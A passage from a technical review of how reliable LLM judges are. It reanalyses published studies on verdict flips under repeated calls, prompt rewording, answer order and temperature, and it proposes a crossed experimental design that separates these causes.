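| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 1.2% | 0.019 | 0.062 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.4% | 0.004 | 0.110 |

The preference figures for individual judges are rough, because 13 of the 20 losses are too small to detect reliably with 130 items. Model size didn't predict the loss within the one family that Bellibatlu and colleagues could compare. On relevance, the losses for Qwen3 models with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters were 0.032, 0.004 and 0.036.

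Each item appears with only one pair of templates, so the results can't show which template is the most stable. A template may look unstable only because it was used on harder items. The results also apply only to the five templates tested for each task, since estimating the effect of wording in general would require sampling many more phrasings.

### What a loss of 0.045 means for a pair

If a judge can only pick X or Y, the expected loss of agreement on a pair is the squared difference between its choice probabilities under the two templates, (p₁ − p₂)². This holds only if the baseline uses repeated runs of both templates. If p₁ = 0.9 and p₂ = 0.6, the correct figure is 0.09. Using only the first template's repeats would give 0.24, and using only the second's would give −0.06, as if rewording made the judge more consistent.

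The method section of the JudgeSense paper refers to reissuing "one template", but its diagram shows both templates being repeated, and the published numbers support the diagram. Llama 3.1 8B's repeats agreed 99.8% of the time on the 250 factuality items. One repeat per item could produce 99.6% or 100%, but nothing in between. Two repeats per item give 500 comparisons, and 499 agreements out of 500 is 99.8%. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 on relevance, the paper gives separate repeat rates of 0.685 and 0.893 for the two templates, which average to the reported 0.789.

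The preference loss of 0.045 therefore corresponds to a root-mean-square shift in p of about 0.21, the square root of 0.045. A root-mean-square gives large changes extra weight, so few pairs may move by that amount. Llama 3.3 70B gave the same preference verdict on every repeat. Its loss of 0.015 comes from complete reversals on 2 of 130 pairs, with no measured change on the other 128. Almost all the judges ran at temperature zero, so most of the average loss probably also comes from a few pairs that reversed completely.

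At a higher temperature, the same change in the judge's preference would produce a much smaller loss. Suppose that a single-token judge has log-odds of +0.2 for X with one template and −0.2 with the other at temperature 1. Lowering the temperature changes the results as follows:

| Temperature | p with each template | Repeats disagree | Different templates disagree | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 and 0.45 | 49.5% | 50.5% | 0.01 |
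| 0.1 | 0.88 and 0.12 | 21% | 79% | 0.58 |
| 0 | 1 and 0 | 0% | 100% | 1 |

The wording has the same effect on the logits in every row. At temperature 1, sampling noise causes almost all the disagreement between templates, while at temperature 0 wording causes all of it. A loss measured at temperature 0 therefore doesn't apply to a judge that runs at temperature 1.

Bellibatlu and colleagues don't interpret results from judges whose repeats agree less than 90% of the time on a task, because a noisy judge can have a small loss even if rewording changes its preferences a lot. In a discarded pilot, a misconfigured generation setting lowered agreement between repeats to 86%, and the wording effect disappeared.

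The rule excludes 11 of the 98 combinations of judge and task. It tends to exclude small losses, because the judges in those combinations have little agreement to lose. Including the 11 combinations lowers the average loss from 0.181 to 0.158 for coherence and from 0.045 to 0.042 for preference, raises it from 0.034 to 0.039 for relevance, and leaves it unchanged for factuality. None of the main conclusions depends on the rule.

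The same problem appeared when Bellibatlu and colleagues ran Claude Haiku 4.5 through an agent harness, the software that lets a model work as an agent. The harness sent items in batches of fifty and didn't allow control of the temperature. On the preference task, the loss fell from 0.081 to 0.012, although the judge became less consistent. Its verdicts differed 11.9% of the time on repeats, up from 3.5%, and 13.1% of the time on reworded prompts, up from 10.4%. Across the four tasks, the loss fell by 40% to 86%.

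The extra noise may come from hidden generation settings or from the batches, since the judge's answer to one item could influence its answers to later items. Either way, an evaluator who uses a judge through such software would need to measure both rates there.

### Clear winners and the missing near ties

The preference items probably understate how often rewording changes ordinary pairwise verdicts. Bellibatlu and colleagues used only pairs with at least two human votes and a clear majority. Of the comparisons they considered, 607 failed their voting rules, most because of this requirement. Voters were unanimous on 98 of the remaining 130 pairs. Some near ties must remain, because two people from an evenly divided population will agree half the time, but they are much rarer than in an unfiltered sample. In Yagubyan's study with fifty repeats per question, switching to an equivalent template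 changed the majority verdict on 5 of 20 questions.

Even with this selection, the average loss of 4.5 percentage points is similar to the 4.3-point excess for answer order on MT-Bench in Norman and colleagues' figures. The two results come from different judges and pairs, so we can't tell from them whether wording matters as much as order.

The effect of wording may also depend on answer order, because a template can change how strongly a judge favors a position. The benchmark presents each pairwise item in both orders but calculates the loss from only one. For Llama 4 Scout on relevance, the published figures imply that rewording changed about 10% of verdicts in the order used for the loss and 23% in the other. Unreadable outputs, 3.5% of this judge's calls, may explain some of the difference. An experiment that tests new templates in only one order could therefore miss much of their effect.

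### Could the scoring method create the effect?

In *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025), Hua, Tang and colleagues argue that much of the reported sensitivity to prompts comes from how researchers score the outputs. They tested seven models on six benchmarks with twelve prompt templates each. Under a common scoring method that picks the answer option with the highest probability, the accuracy of Google's Gemma 2 on the science exam ARC-Challenge ranged from 0.25 to 0.90 across templates, with a standard deviation of 0.28. When Gemini 2.0 Flash judged the written answers instead, the standard deviation fell to 0.005. The average correlation between the rankings of four models under different templates also rose from 0.30 to 0.92.

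The results show that rigid scoring can make a model look far more sensitive to prompt wording than it is. Even with human marking, at least one of the twelve templates changed whether the answer was correct on 27% of the sampled questions. However, Hua and colleagues varied the prompts given to the models that answered the questions, not the judge's instructions. Their judge also compared each answer with the correct one, which is usually easier than choosing between two open-ended responses.

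Bellibatlu and colleagues reply that if a judge is meant to absorb the differences caused by other models' prompts, someone has to measure how sensitive the judge is to its own prompt. They also argue that their strict parsing and small sets of permitted outputs prevent the scoring method from inflating the loss. The first point is convincing, but strict parsing doesn't fully answer the objection. It counts an unreadable output as a disagreement, so a template that causes more formatting errors looks as if it changed the judge's verdict.

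This happened with Claude Sonnet 4.5 on relevance. Its outputs were unreadable 33% of the time with one set of templates and 12% with the other, and it refused a quarter of the calls. The measured loss of 0.158 is therefore weak evidence about its preferences, and the paper doesn't treat it as evidence of a wording effect. Most of the other judges had few unreadable outputs. On the preference task, Gemini 3.7 Flash, Gemma 4 31B, Kimi K3, Magistral Small, Qwen 2.5 72B, Qwen3-32B and Qwen3.7 Flash had none, and their average loss was still 0.032, so scoring explains some individual results but not the whole effect.

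### Typos, line breaks and synonyms

Smaller edits to a prompt are less likely to change what the judge is being asked to assess. In *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026), Choi, Park and colleagues compared an original prompt with versions that contained typos, extra line breaks or synonyms for five verbs or adjectives. They treat a fully reworded prompt as a new measuring instrument that needs its own test. Seven judges rated summaries, conversations and images at temperature zero.

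Their statistical model comes from educational testing, where it separates a student's ability from the difficulty of the questions. Here, every version of the prompt shares the same estimate of an answer's quality, θ. The probability of a rating of at least r is

1 / (1 + exp(−α(θ − βᵣ))).

The parameter α measures how sharply ratings change with quality, much like the steepness k. The threshold βᵣ is the quality at which the judge is equally likely to give a rating below r or a rating of at least r. Each prompt version has its own α and thresholds, so in principle we can tell a more decisive judge from a stricter one.

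For each version of the prompt, Choi and colleagues measure how much estimated quality varies among answers with the same rating. Their consistency score is the standard deviation of this figure across versions, divided by its mean, and they regard scores below 0.1 as acceptable. No judge met that threshold on every criterion. GPT-4o scored between 0.05 and 0.06 on three criteria for summaries but 0.29 on coherence, and GPT-4o-mini scored 0.60 on fluency.

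Small edits can therefore affect how some judges use a rating scale, but the score can't be converted into a flip rate, because a judge could show the same spread of quality within each rating under two versions of the prompt and still rate individual answers differently. The study didn't compare the edited prompts with repeats of the original, so some of the variation could be noise that remains at temperature zero.

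More detailed instructions often improved consistency for conversations, and Choi and colleagues report that step-by-step reasoning improved it further. However, the effect of reasoning depends on the judge. With reasoning, GPT-4o's score on naturalness improved from 0.10 to 0.01, while GPT-4o-mini's worsened from 0.21 to 0.47. Reasoning made Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o-mini and Qwen3-30B less consistent on all five criteria.

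### The same prompt can affect judges in opposite ways

*Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* (Mehrabi, Aliannejadi and Siro, 2026) tested this on a larger scale, with nine prompting strategies, four open-weight judges and 27 languages. The strategies included worked examples, step-by-step reasoning, an assigned role, and instructions translated into the language of the text. The judges gave about 1.07 million scores from 1 to 5, mostly to reference answers written by people.

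The choice of strategy alone explained 1.2% of the variance in scores, and the choice of judge explained 8.7%. The interaction between them, or how much a strategy's effect depends on the judge, explained 5.6%. Translating the instructions raised the average score by 0.83 points for Gemma 3 but lowered it by 0.32 for Aya Expanse, a multilingual model from Cohere, so averaging the results for these judges would hide much of the effect on each.

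Gemma's scores were unusually low with the plain English prompt and rose with the other strategies, which may explain some of the interaction. Native speakers checked only some of the translations, so a poor translation could also have affected one judge more than another. Most of the strategies change the procedure or the information in the prompt, not just its phrasing. The study measured scores, which can shift without changing a pairwise verdict.

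Clearer criteria help some judges more than others. Verma and colleagues found that a structured rubric brought judgments of tool use up to 6.5 percentage points closer to the reference for one combination of judge and answering model. For another combination, the rubric helped less, and on hard questions it moved judgments further from the reference.

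## What does a study with fifty repeats per question show about the causes?

Yagubyan's *The Coin Flip Judge?* covers 29 questions in ten categories, from mathematics and coding to role-play and ethics. GPT-4o-mini wrote one answer to each question and GPT-4o wrote the other. Two judges, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, each compared every pair of answers 50 times at temperature 1. Each judge also scored every answer separately 50 times on a scale from 1 to 10. The comparisons and scores took 8,700 calls in total. Smaller experiments tested temperature zero and a second prompt template.

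| | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4.1-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Mean minority share | 13.3% | 13.9% |
| Median minority share | 4% | 6% |
| Highest minority share | 46% | 56% |
| Questions above 20% | 8 | 8 |
| Questions with 50 identical verdicts | 11 | 14 |
| Mean gap between the two answers' scores | 0.19 | 0.36 |
| Mean minority share at temperature zero | 2.8% | 7.9% |

The counts of questions with 50 identical verdicts come from the appendix, which lists every question. The paper's summary gives 8 and 10 instead, but its other figures match the appendix.

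Few questions fall near the overall mean of 13.6%, because most are either almost perfectly stable or very unstable. The individual shares also narrow the disagreement rate to between 18% and 21%, so a rerun would change about one verdict in five.

The 56% comes from a reasoning question on which GPT-4.1-mini's most common verdict was a tie, in 22 of 50 calls. The other 28 calls picked a winner. Neither answer can have won more than 22 of those, so each won at least six. The judge therefore reversed its choice of winner on this question, and also switched between picking a winner and calling a tie.

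### Flips on close answers

Yagubyan chose pairs in which both answers were good but differed in style or approach. The study is a useful stress test, but without some clearly unequal pairs, it can't show that closeness causes flips. Yagubyan also splits the questions into easy ones, with a mean flip rate of 2.9%, and hard ones, with 23.6%, but defines a hard question as one with a flip rate of at least 10%, averaged over the two judges. This is the circular definition of difficulty again, and it guarantees a difference between the groups.

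The two judges were also unstable on different questions. Their flip rates across the 29 questions correlated at only about 0.1. Each judge had a flip rate above 20% on eight questions, but only two of those questions were the same for both judges, about as many as would overlap by chance. On one mathematics question, GPT-4o-mini's verdicts split 27 to 23, while GPT-4.1-mini gave the same verdict all 50 times.

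The low correlation between the two judges' flip rates suggests that instability depends heavily on how a particular judge evaluates a particular pair. If the true quality gap alone determined how often verdicts flip, both judges should have flipped most on the same questions. The low correlation is only moderate evidence against the explanation that flips come from near-tied answers, because all the pairs are close and the gaps may vary too little to produce a strong correlation.

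Yagubyan reports that a question's category explains about 31% of the variance in flip rates, while the judge's identity explains almost none, and concludes that task type matters much more. The judge's identity explains so little because the judges have similar average flip rates, but they can still differ widely on particular questions. GPT-4o-mini had no flips on the two ethics questions, where GPT-4.1-mini averaged 27%. The 31% is also weaker evidence than it seems, since sorting the same results into ten categories at random would explain about 16% of the variance on average.

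### What does "A" stand for?

With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, "A" won the majority of calls on 21 of the 29 questions, or 72%. Yagubyan interprets this as a bias toward the first position. However, the paper uses "A" both for the answer shown first and for the answer that GPT-4o-mini wrote. It reports randomizing the order between calls, so these shouldn't be the same thing. What the 72% means depends on what the verdicts record:

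| What "A" records | What the 72% would mean | What a flip rate of zero would mean |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini's answer, in random order | The judge usually preferred that answer | The same answer won in both orders |
| The first position, in random order | The judge usually preferred the first position | The same position won, whichever answer was there |
| Both, because GPT-4o-mini's answer always came first | The judge preferred the answer, the position or both | The same answer won in one fixed order |

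In the first case, the 72% may mean that the judge favored its own writing or that GPT-4o-mini's answers were better. It isn't evidence of position bias, which would appear as flips.

The second case would reverse the meaning of the stability results. A judge that firmly preferred one answer would see it first about half the time, so its flip rate would be close to 50%. A flip rate near zero would mean that the judge ignored the content and followed the position. GPT-4o-mini had flip rates of 6% or less on 17 questions (59% of the set), so swapping the answers would have to change nearly every verdict on those questions. Norman and colleagues found that a swap changed only 12.7% of this judge's verdicts on MT-Bench and 38.0% on JudgeBench. They used different pairs, but the comparison makes the second case unlikely.

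The third case, a fixed answer order, contradicts the reported randomization but would explain some of the paper's other statements. Yagubyan defines consistency for a fixed order and writes that separating position bias from a judge's preference for its own answers would require a new study. The existing calls could already separate the two if the order was random and recorded. If the order was fixed, none of the flips came from swapping the answers.

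The paper's question-by-question test has the same problem. The paper reports significant position bias on 24 of 29 questions for each judge. The test checks whether the verdicts differ from an even split, so at least 33 of the 50 verdicts on a question must match for the result to be significant. If "A" stands for a particular answer, a significant result means only that the judge preferred one answer fairly consistently.

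The data don't establish that the judges differ in this respect either. With GPT-4.1-mini, "A" won 17 questions, "B" won 9 and 3 were tied. On only six questions did "A" win with one judge but not the other, and on five of those it won with GPT-4o-mini. If each of the six were equally likely to go either way, a split at least that uneven would occur 22% of the time.

### What varied at temperature zero?

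Yagubyan also repeated the comparisons ten times per question at temperature zero. The mean minority share fell by 79% for GPT-4o-mini, to 2.8%, and by 43% for GPT-4.1-mini, to 7.9%. A small part of the fall comes from making ten calls instead of fifty, since ten calls at temperature 1 would have given about 12% and 13%. Yagubyan attributes the remaining flips to the serving system, whose rounding can vary with the load.

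Answer order could produce the same result. The paper doesn't report whether the order still varied at temperature zero. Suppose it did, and a deterministic judge picked whichever answer came first on a few pairs. In ten calls with random orders, the less common order appears 3.8 times on average, so each of these pairs would have an expected minority share of about 38%. About two such pairs out of 29 would produce the mean reported for GPT-4o-mini, and about six would produce the mean for GPT-4.1-mini.

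Nobody has tested this explanation on Yagubyan's calls, but the published figures are compatible with it. GPT-4.1-mini's verdicts changed on seven questions, with an average minority share of about 33%. If answer order drove the changes on all seven, the average would typically fall within about four percentage points of 38%, so 33% is a little low but not surprising.

Other studies show that order effects of this size are plausible. If GPT-4o-mini were as sensitive to order here as it was on MT-Bench, where Norman and colleagues also ran it at temperature zero, random orders would produce a mean minority share of about 4.8%, more than the 2.8% observed. In *Auditing Pairwise Equivalence Judgments* (2026), a judge at temperature zero decided whether pairs of research hypotheses were equivalent. Repeating the comparisons in the same order changed none of 180 decisions, while reversing the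 order changed five. Randomizing the order across repeats would therefore have produced occasional flips.

Serving noise is also still a good explanation. Ayyagari kept the answer order fixed and still found disagreement rates between 0.13% and 9.7%. If each unstable question had only two different verdicts, GPT-4.1-mini's figures would imply a disagreement rate of 10% to 12%. A rate slightly above Ayyagari's range wouldn't be surprising, because Yagubyan's pairs were chosen to be close.

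The disagreement rate on the unstable questions alone might help distinguish the explanations. It would average 50% if answer order were the only cause. For Ayyagari's judges, it was between 30% and 40% across the pilots and the main experiment. For GPT-4.1-mini, again assuming two verdicts per question, it was between 40% and 48%, which is too close to both 50% and the range for Ayyagari's judges to tell which it matches from seven questions.

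The uncertainty about order also affects how to explain the fall in the flip rate. If the order varied at both temperatures, the fall must come mainly from reduced sampling noise, because a judge driven only by order would flip just as often at temperature 0. If the order varied only at temperature 1, some of the fall could come from fixing it, and the remaining flips would be serving noise. The paper describes the experiment as a repeat of the pairwise comparison, which fits the first possibility. Norman and colleagues also cite earlier studies that make sampling noise a likely cause. In those studies, judges repeated the same verdict over 95% of the time at temperature 0 but as little as 70% of the time at temperature 1.

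### Five changed majorities

To test prompt wording, Yagubyan took ten questions, one from each category, and had each judge compare the answers 20 times with each of two templates. The majority verdict differed between the templates in 5 of the 20 combinations of judge and question, two for GPT-4o-mini and three for GPT-4.1-mini. That is 25%, with a 95% confidence interval of 9% to 49%. The interval treats the 20 results as independent, although both judges saw the same ten questions.

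Some majorities would change even if the template stayed the same, because each rests on only 20 calls. The next table gives the chance that two sets of 20 calls with the same choice probability p produce different majorities. The result depends on what happens after a 10–10 split, so the table includes two rules:

| p | 10–10 splits broken at random | 10–10 splits never count as a change |
|---|---|---|
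| 0.5 | 50% | 34% |
| 0.6 | 30% | 19% |
| 0.7 | 6% | 3% |
| 0.8 | 0.3% | 0.1% |

A changed majority is therefore strong evidence of a template effect only if the question is stable. The paper doesn't identify the ten questions, but the minority shares from the 50-call experiment give a rough estimate of how many majorities would change by chance. With even splits broken at random, the estimate is about 1.4 of the 20 majorities for a typical choice of one question per category, and about 2.6 if the ten questions were the least stable in their categories. The five observed changes exceed both figures, but they are too few to give a useful estimate of how many the template caused.

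The change in flip rates is better evidence. The flip rate changed by an average of 13.4 percentage points between the two templates, ignoring direction. With only two possible verdicts, two sets of 20 calls with the same choice probability would differ by at most about 11 points on average, whatever that probability is. For the many questions with almost no flips, the difference should be close to zero. The second template therefore probably changed the judges' choice probabilities on some questions. Comparing two random sets of 20 from the 50 original calls per question could check this directly, by showing how much the results vary without a new template. JudgeSense used repeats of both templates for this purpose.

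Even a real effect of the template wouldn't necessarily be an effect of wording. Yagubyan calls the templates semantically equivalent, but under the first, the judge must assess quality, helpfulness, correctness and completeness, and return only a label. Under the second, it must decide which answer better satisfies the user's request, and think step by step. The second template may therefore change both the criteria and the amount of text the judge samples before its verdict. Yagubyan found that the second template generally made verdicts less consistent, and Li and colleagues found the same when they added reasoning to a judge's prompt.

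### Clear winners with almost equal scores

The average gap between the two answers' scores was 0.19 points for GPT-4o-mini and 0.36 for GPT-4.1-mini, but on many questions the judges still picked the same winner almost every time. Yagubyan calls this the pairwise–pointwise gap and concludes that forcing judges to choose makes them amplify differences that don't exist.

The template allowed ties, so the judges didn't have to pick a winner. A tie was the most common verdict on three questions for GPT-4.1-mini and on none for GPT-4o-mini.

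Another problem is that the statistical test behind the conclusion compares the two models' scores over the whole set, rather than question by question. It finds no significant difference for either judge. But if each model gave the better answer to half of the questions, by a full point each time, the differences would cancel and the test would still find nothing, even though no question had tied answers.

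The scores are precise enough to suggest that some of the differences are real. Yagubyan gives a margin of error of 1.2 points for a single score, but each answer has 50 scores, so the margin for the difference between two averages is only about 0.23 points. If the answers in every pair were exactly equal, noise would produce an average gap of about 0.10 points, assuming the noise was similar for both judges. The observed gaps are roughly two and four times as large.

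One answer can also win consistently when the score gap is small. The answers averaged 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10, which leaves little room at the top of the scale for the better one to stand out. A direct comparison can show a difference that doesn't appear in separate scores. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) gives an example with GPT-5 as the judge. On a scale from 0 to 100, the judge used only about 20 different values and gave both answers the same score in 67% of pairs. When it compared the answers directly in a sample of 7,000 pairs, it almost always picked a winner, even though ties were allowed, and it was better at identifying the stronger answer.

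However, a hidden preference may have nothing to do with quality. *Louder, Longer, Livelier* (2026) tested judges of recorded speech and averaged their verdicts over both orders. One judge gave louder recordings the same scores as quieter ones but chose the louder ones 59% of the time in direct comparisons. Another gave about 85% of recordings the same score with and without added silence, but chose the version with silence only 7% of the time. Text judges may behave similarly, since *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* cites evidence that pairwise comparisons agree better with human judgments than separate scores do, but are more biased by length and tone.

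The small gaps in Yagubyan's study could therefore mean that the pairwise verdicts exaggerate trivial differences, or that the scores understate important ones. Human ratings of the same answers could help decide which, but the study included none.

A judge's scores and verdicts can also contradict each other. In *TrustJudge*, Wang, Song and colleagues call it a score–comparison inconsistency when the answer with the lower score wins the direct comparison. With Llama 3.1 70B as the judge, they found this in 23.3% of cases and reduced it to 14.9% with a different evaluation method. Something similar may have happened in Yagubyan's study. If "A" stands for GPT-4o-mini's answers, they won on most questions with both judges, although their average score was slightly lower.

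Yagubyan also finds that 45% of the variance in the scores is noise within a question and describes the scores' reliability as poor to moderate. That share depends on both the judge and the answers chosen. Nearly all the answers were good, so their true scores varied little and noise made up a large share of the variance. The same amount of noise would make up a much smaller share in a set that included some bad answers.

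### What survives the reanalysis

At the default temperature, both judges often gave different verdicts on the same close pair. Most of these changes came from a minority of questions, which were not the same for the two judges. These findings hold whatever "A" records, although the changes may combine sampling noise with the effect of answer order. Setting the temperature to zero didn't guarantee that either judge would repeat its verdict. Changing the template probably affected some verdicts too, through either the new template's wording or its request for reasoning.

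Noise also can't explain all the disagreement between the judges. Their majority verdicts differed on 7 of the 29 questions. On one of the seven, GPT-4o-mini chose "A" in all 50 calls, while GPT-4.1-mini chose "B" in 45 of 50. More repeats would only make each judge's preference clearer.

Yagubyan used the same data to estimate how many calls a majority vote needs. A single call matched the majority of all 50 calls 86.6% of the time, a majority of three matched it about 90% of the time, and a majority of eleven matched it 95% of the time. For the questions classified as hard, it took 15 calls to reach 90%, and even 50 weren't enough for 95%. The paper describes the mismatches as incorrect outcomes and estimates that a 100-question benchmark would contain about 14 of them. But the reference is the judge's own majority verdict, so these figures measure only how well a smaller number of calls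 predicts the majority of all 50.

That reference is unreliable on the least stable questions. GPT-4o-mini's verdicts split 27 to 23 on each of two questions. If the true probability of the winning verdict were 0.54, another 50 calls would produce the opposite majority about 29% of the time. The near-even split therefore describes the judge's behavior on these questions more reliably than the winning verdict does.

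## What experiment would separate the causes from sampling noise?

Each possible cause of a flip would produce different results when an evaluator changes one thing at a time. The table lists these results for each cause acting alone. "Excess" means disagreement above the rate between identical repeats, and the last column assumes that the judge must pick a winner.

| Cause | Repeat the identical prompt | Lower the temperature | Swap the order | Reword the template | Widen the quality gap | Submit two identical answers |
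|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling noise | Flips | Fewer flips, none at zero | No excess | No excess | Fewer flips | Each position wins about half the time |
| Serving nondeterminism | Flips | Flips remain at zero | No excess | No excess | Fewer flips | Either position can win |
| Near-equality | Flips only if some noise is present | Close pairs stabilize last | No excess | No excess | Flips disappear | Each position wins about half the time |
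| Position effect | No flips | Excess after a swap usually grows | Excess | No excess | Less excess | One position wins more often |
| Wording effect | No flips | Excess after rewording usually grows | No excess | Excess | Less excess | The favored position may change |

When two answers are nearly tied, sampling noise, answer order or prompt wording can more easily change the winner, but the near-tie doesn't cause variation by itself. The experiment therefore has to measure how each of those three effects depends on how close the answers are.

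Several results fit more than one cause and need a further test:

| Result | Causes that predict it | Test that separates them |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats disagree | Sampling noise, serving nondeterminism | Set the temperature to zero |
| Close pairs flip at temperature zero | Near-equality, serving nondeterminism | Judge the same pairs with batch-invariant kernels |
| Two calls in opposite orders disagree | Position effect, noise | Compare with repeats in the same order |
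| Two calls with different templates disagree | Wording effect, noise, changed criteria | Repeat both templates and check that they ask for the same judgment |
| Flips become rarer as the gap widens | All five | Measure repeats, swaps and rewordings separately at each gap |
| One position wins on identical answers | Preference for a place, preference for a label | Reverse the labels |

Near-ties and serving nondeterminism overlap as causes of reversals. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains that running the same prompt in a different batch can change the top token when the two highest token scores are close.

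Lowering the temperature is not a conclusive test on its own, because it can reduce sampling noise while increasing the disagreement due to answer order and prompt wording. Feng, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges*, had Qwen3.6-27B judge 40 pairs in both orders under 48 prompt templates, with four repeats of each combination. When they lowered the temperature from 1 to 0, disagreement between identical calls fell from 35.4% to 0.6%, but the contribution to total disagreement rose from 1.1 to 5.4 percentage points for template and from 5.5 to 17.8 for order. An evaluator who shuffles the order on every call would see only the net change. The experiment should therefore run at both the judge's normal temperature and zero, recording the order and template each time.

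### Crossing pairs, orders and templates

If every call uses a new template, a judge that picks at random looks the same as one that always picks answer X under half the templates and answer Y under the rest. Running each template several times distinguishes the two, as Feng and colleagues point out.

A crossed design also varies answer order. The judge sees every pair in both orders under every template, with several repeats of each combination. Ten templates give 20 combinations, or cells, per pair. Verdicts within a cell differ only because of sampling noise. Comparing cells that differ only in order shows the position effect, and comparing cells that differ only in template shows the wording effect.

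Crossing also reveals effects that cancel in the averages. Suppose a judge picks X with these probabilities:

| | X first | X second |
|---|---|---|
| Template 1 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Template 2 | 0.5 | 0.9 |

Template 1 makes the judge favor the first answer, and template 2 makes it favor the second. Changing the template in a fixed order shifts the choice probability by 0.4. These effects cancel out in the averages, since X wins 70% of the time under each template when averaged over orders, and 70% of the time in each order when averaged over templates. Statisticians call the dependence of the position effect on the template an interaction, and only a design that includes all four combinations of template and order can measure it.

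The judge must compare every pair of answers using every prompt template. Otherwise, a template may look unstable only because it was used on the near-tied pairs. This is why JudgeSense couldn't rank its templates.

Randomizing the answer order can leave it unbalanced. Over ten calls, each order comes up exactly five times only about a quarter of the time. Suppose a judge always picks the first answer, and X comes first in seven of ten calls under one template and three of ten under another. X then wins 70% of the time under one template and 30% under the other, which looks like a wording effect. Giving every combination of template and order the same number of repeats prevents this.

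The evaluator also has to log the answer order in each call, because a judge's preference for one position can't be detected without it. In *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026), human voters chose the second of two randomly ordered answers almost exactly half the time, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose it over 60% of the time.

The log should record which answer won and the position it was in. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test of judges, found that verdicts stayed the same after the answers were swapped in 64.8% of comparisons on average. Judges chose whichever answer came first in both orders in 15.0% of comparisons, and whichever came second in 4.2%. The remaining 16% presumably changed between a win and a tie. Reporting only the average preference for the first position would hide most of the changed verdicts.

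Each call should contain only one pair. *Judged in Company* (2026) tested judges that graded several items in one prompt. Regrouping the items at random changed 14.8% of decisions for five models with 4 to 9 billion parameters and 10.1% for four models with 14 to 32 billion. Grouping pairs to save money would add this source of variation to the ones the experiment is meant to separate.

The experimenter needs to decide in advance whether to let the judge declare a tie. *BayesJudge* proves that forced choices can't reveal how often a judge would have done so. If X wins 60% of forced choices, the same judge with a tie option might have picked X 60% of the time and Y 40%, or X 30%, Y 20% and a tie 50%. Forced-choice templates measure small preferences better, while templates with a tie option show whether the judge rates the answers as equal. The experiment can include both, but comparing them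 tests the effect of the tie option, not of wording.

### Widening the gap on purpose

To test whether closeness in quality causes flips, the evaluator has to change the quality gap between the answers and keep everything else the same. The evaluator can take a good answer, make copies with one, two, three or more errors, and have the judge compare the original with each copy. Every comparison uses the same question, so an ambiguous question can't explain any drop in flips as the number of errors grows.

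In *LLM Judges Have Dark Current*, Usami, Hara and colleagues (2026) built a similar scale from ten tasks with five requirements each. The better answer in each pair met every requirement the worse one met and at least one more, so it was clear which should win. When the answers differed by one requirement, Llama 3.1 8B picked the better one 61% of the time, Qwen2.5 14B 100% and Qwen2.5 32B 94%. When they differed by five, all three judges always picked the better one. The experiment tested whether judges noticed known differences and ran them at temperature zero, so it doesn't show how the noise between repeats depends on the gap between the answers.

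Adding requirements also tends to make an answer longer. Replacing a true statement with a false one of about the same length avoids this. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, wrote such replacements for 15 science questions. In an answer about refrigerators, Zhu replaced the statement that the refrigerant evaporates by absorbing heat with one that evaporation releases heat into the interior. Zhu left out some true statements without replacing them, so the number of sentences still correlated at 0.63 with the number of correct points. Replacing every omitted statement with a false one would keep the number of sentences constant.

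*When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* tested 15 judges and found a strong preference for longer answers in cheap models but none in the most capable ones. If the experiment doesn't control for length, the same pair could be nearly tied for one judge and clearly unequal for another.

Someone other than the judge has to verify the errors. For factual answers, two people can independently check that the replacement is false and that the two versions read equally well. For code, a program can run the check. Usami and colleagues created 96 programming tasks, each with a correct program, an equivalent one written differently and a faulty one, and checked the programs on all 51,960 allowed inputs. Three judges that could declare ties did so for every equivalent pair, in both orders and under both sets of instructions. The tasks were simple, but they show how to create answers that look different and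 have a verified gap of zero.

Errors also differ in how easily a judge misses them. In Zhu's experiment, Claude Haiku 4.5 wrongly credited answers with 10.4% of the points they lacked, and 5 of 130 checklist statements accounted for 25 of its 85 mistakes. If an easily missed error always came first in the series, adding the first error would seem to have little effect. Evaluators should therefore vary which error comes first from question to question. Each copy should also keep the errors of the copy before it, so that more errors always means a worse answer.

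### Natural near ties

Planting errors in answers can show that closeness can cause flips, but not that it causes most flips in ordinary use. The experiment therefore also needs unedited pairs, with the gap in quality measured by the margin of human votes. Each answer should appear first for half the voters, and the voters should apply the same criteria as the judge. Each pair needs many votes, because even with 20 voters the vote share has a standard error of about 11 percentage points when opinion is evenly divided.

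The people who vote on whether two answers are equal must not be the judge's designers. Usami and colleagues excluded 51 pairs of supposedly equivalent answers from their analysis because nobody had independently confirmed the equivalence. They allowed unequal answers in a pair to differ in length by at most 20 words and 25%. This rule is practical for natural pairs too.

If flips become rarer as planted errors accumulate but don't depend on the vote margin, vote margins may be a poor measure of the gap the judge responds to, or ordinary flips may mostly have another cause. Testing natural pairs with a verified error in one answer would help decide between these explanations. If correcting that error changes the flip rate in the same way as correcting a planted one, vote margins are probably a poor measure of the gap.

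### Identical answers and reversed labels

When both answers are identical, any preference must come from their positions or labels. In the choice model, d is then zero, so we can use the judge's choice probabilities, if they are available, to calculate b, its advantage for the first position.

Testing a judge on identical answers reveals position bias only if the judge can't declare a tie. Usami and colleagues gave three judges 40 pairs of identical text with a tie option, and all three declared a tie every time. But when the answers met the same requirements in different words, Llama 3.1 8B picked the same position in both orders on 58 of 60 pairs. It would have passed a test that used identical answers and allowed ties, despite following position almost completely. The evaluator should therefore force a choice between identical answers and also test differently worded answers of equal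 quality.

The same-quality pairs also separate position preference from other preferences. Like Llama, Qwen2.5 14B picked a winner on nearly all of them. But it chose the same position in both orders on 32 pairs and the same answer in both orders on 27, so almost half of its choices reflected something in the text.

A test that compares identical answers must use answers with real text. Llama picked a winner in all 80 comparisons of two empty or blank answers, although it had declared ties on ordinary text. Pooling the two kinds of comparison would have given it a false preference rate of 67%, when its rate on real answers was zero.

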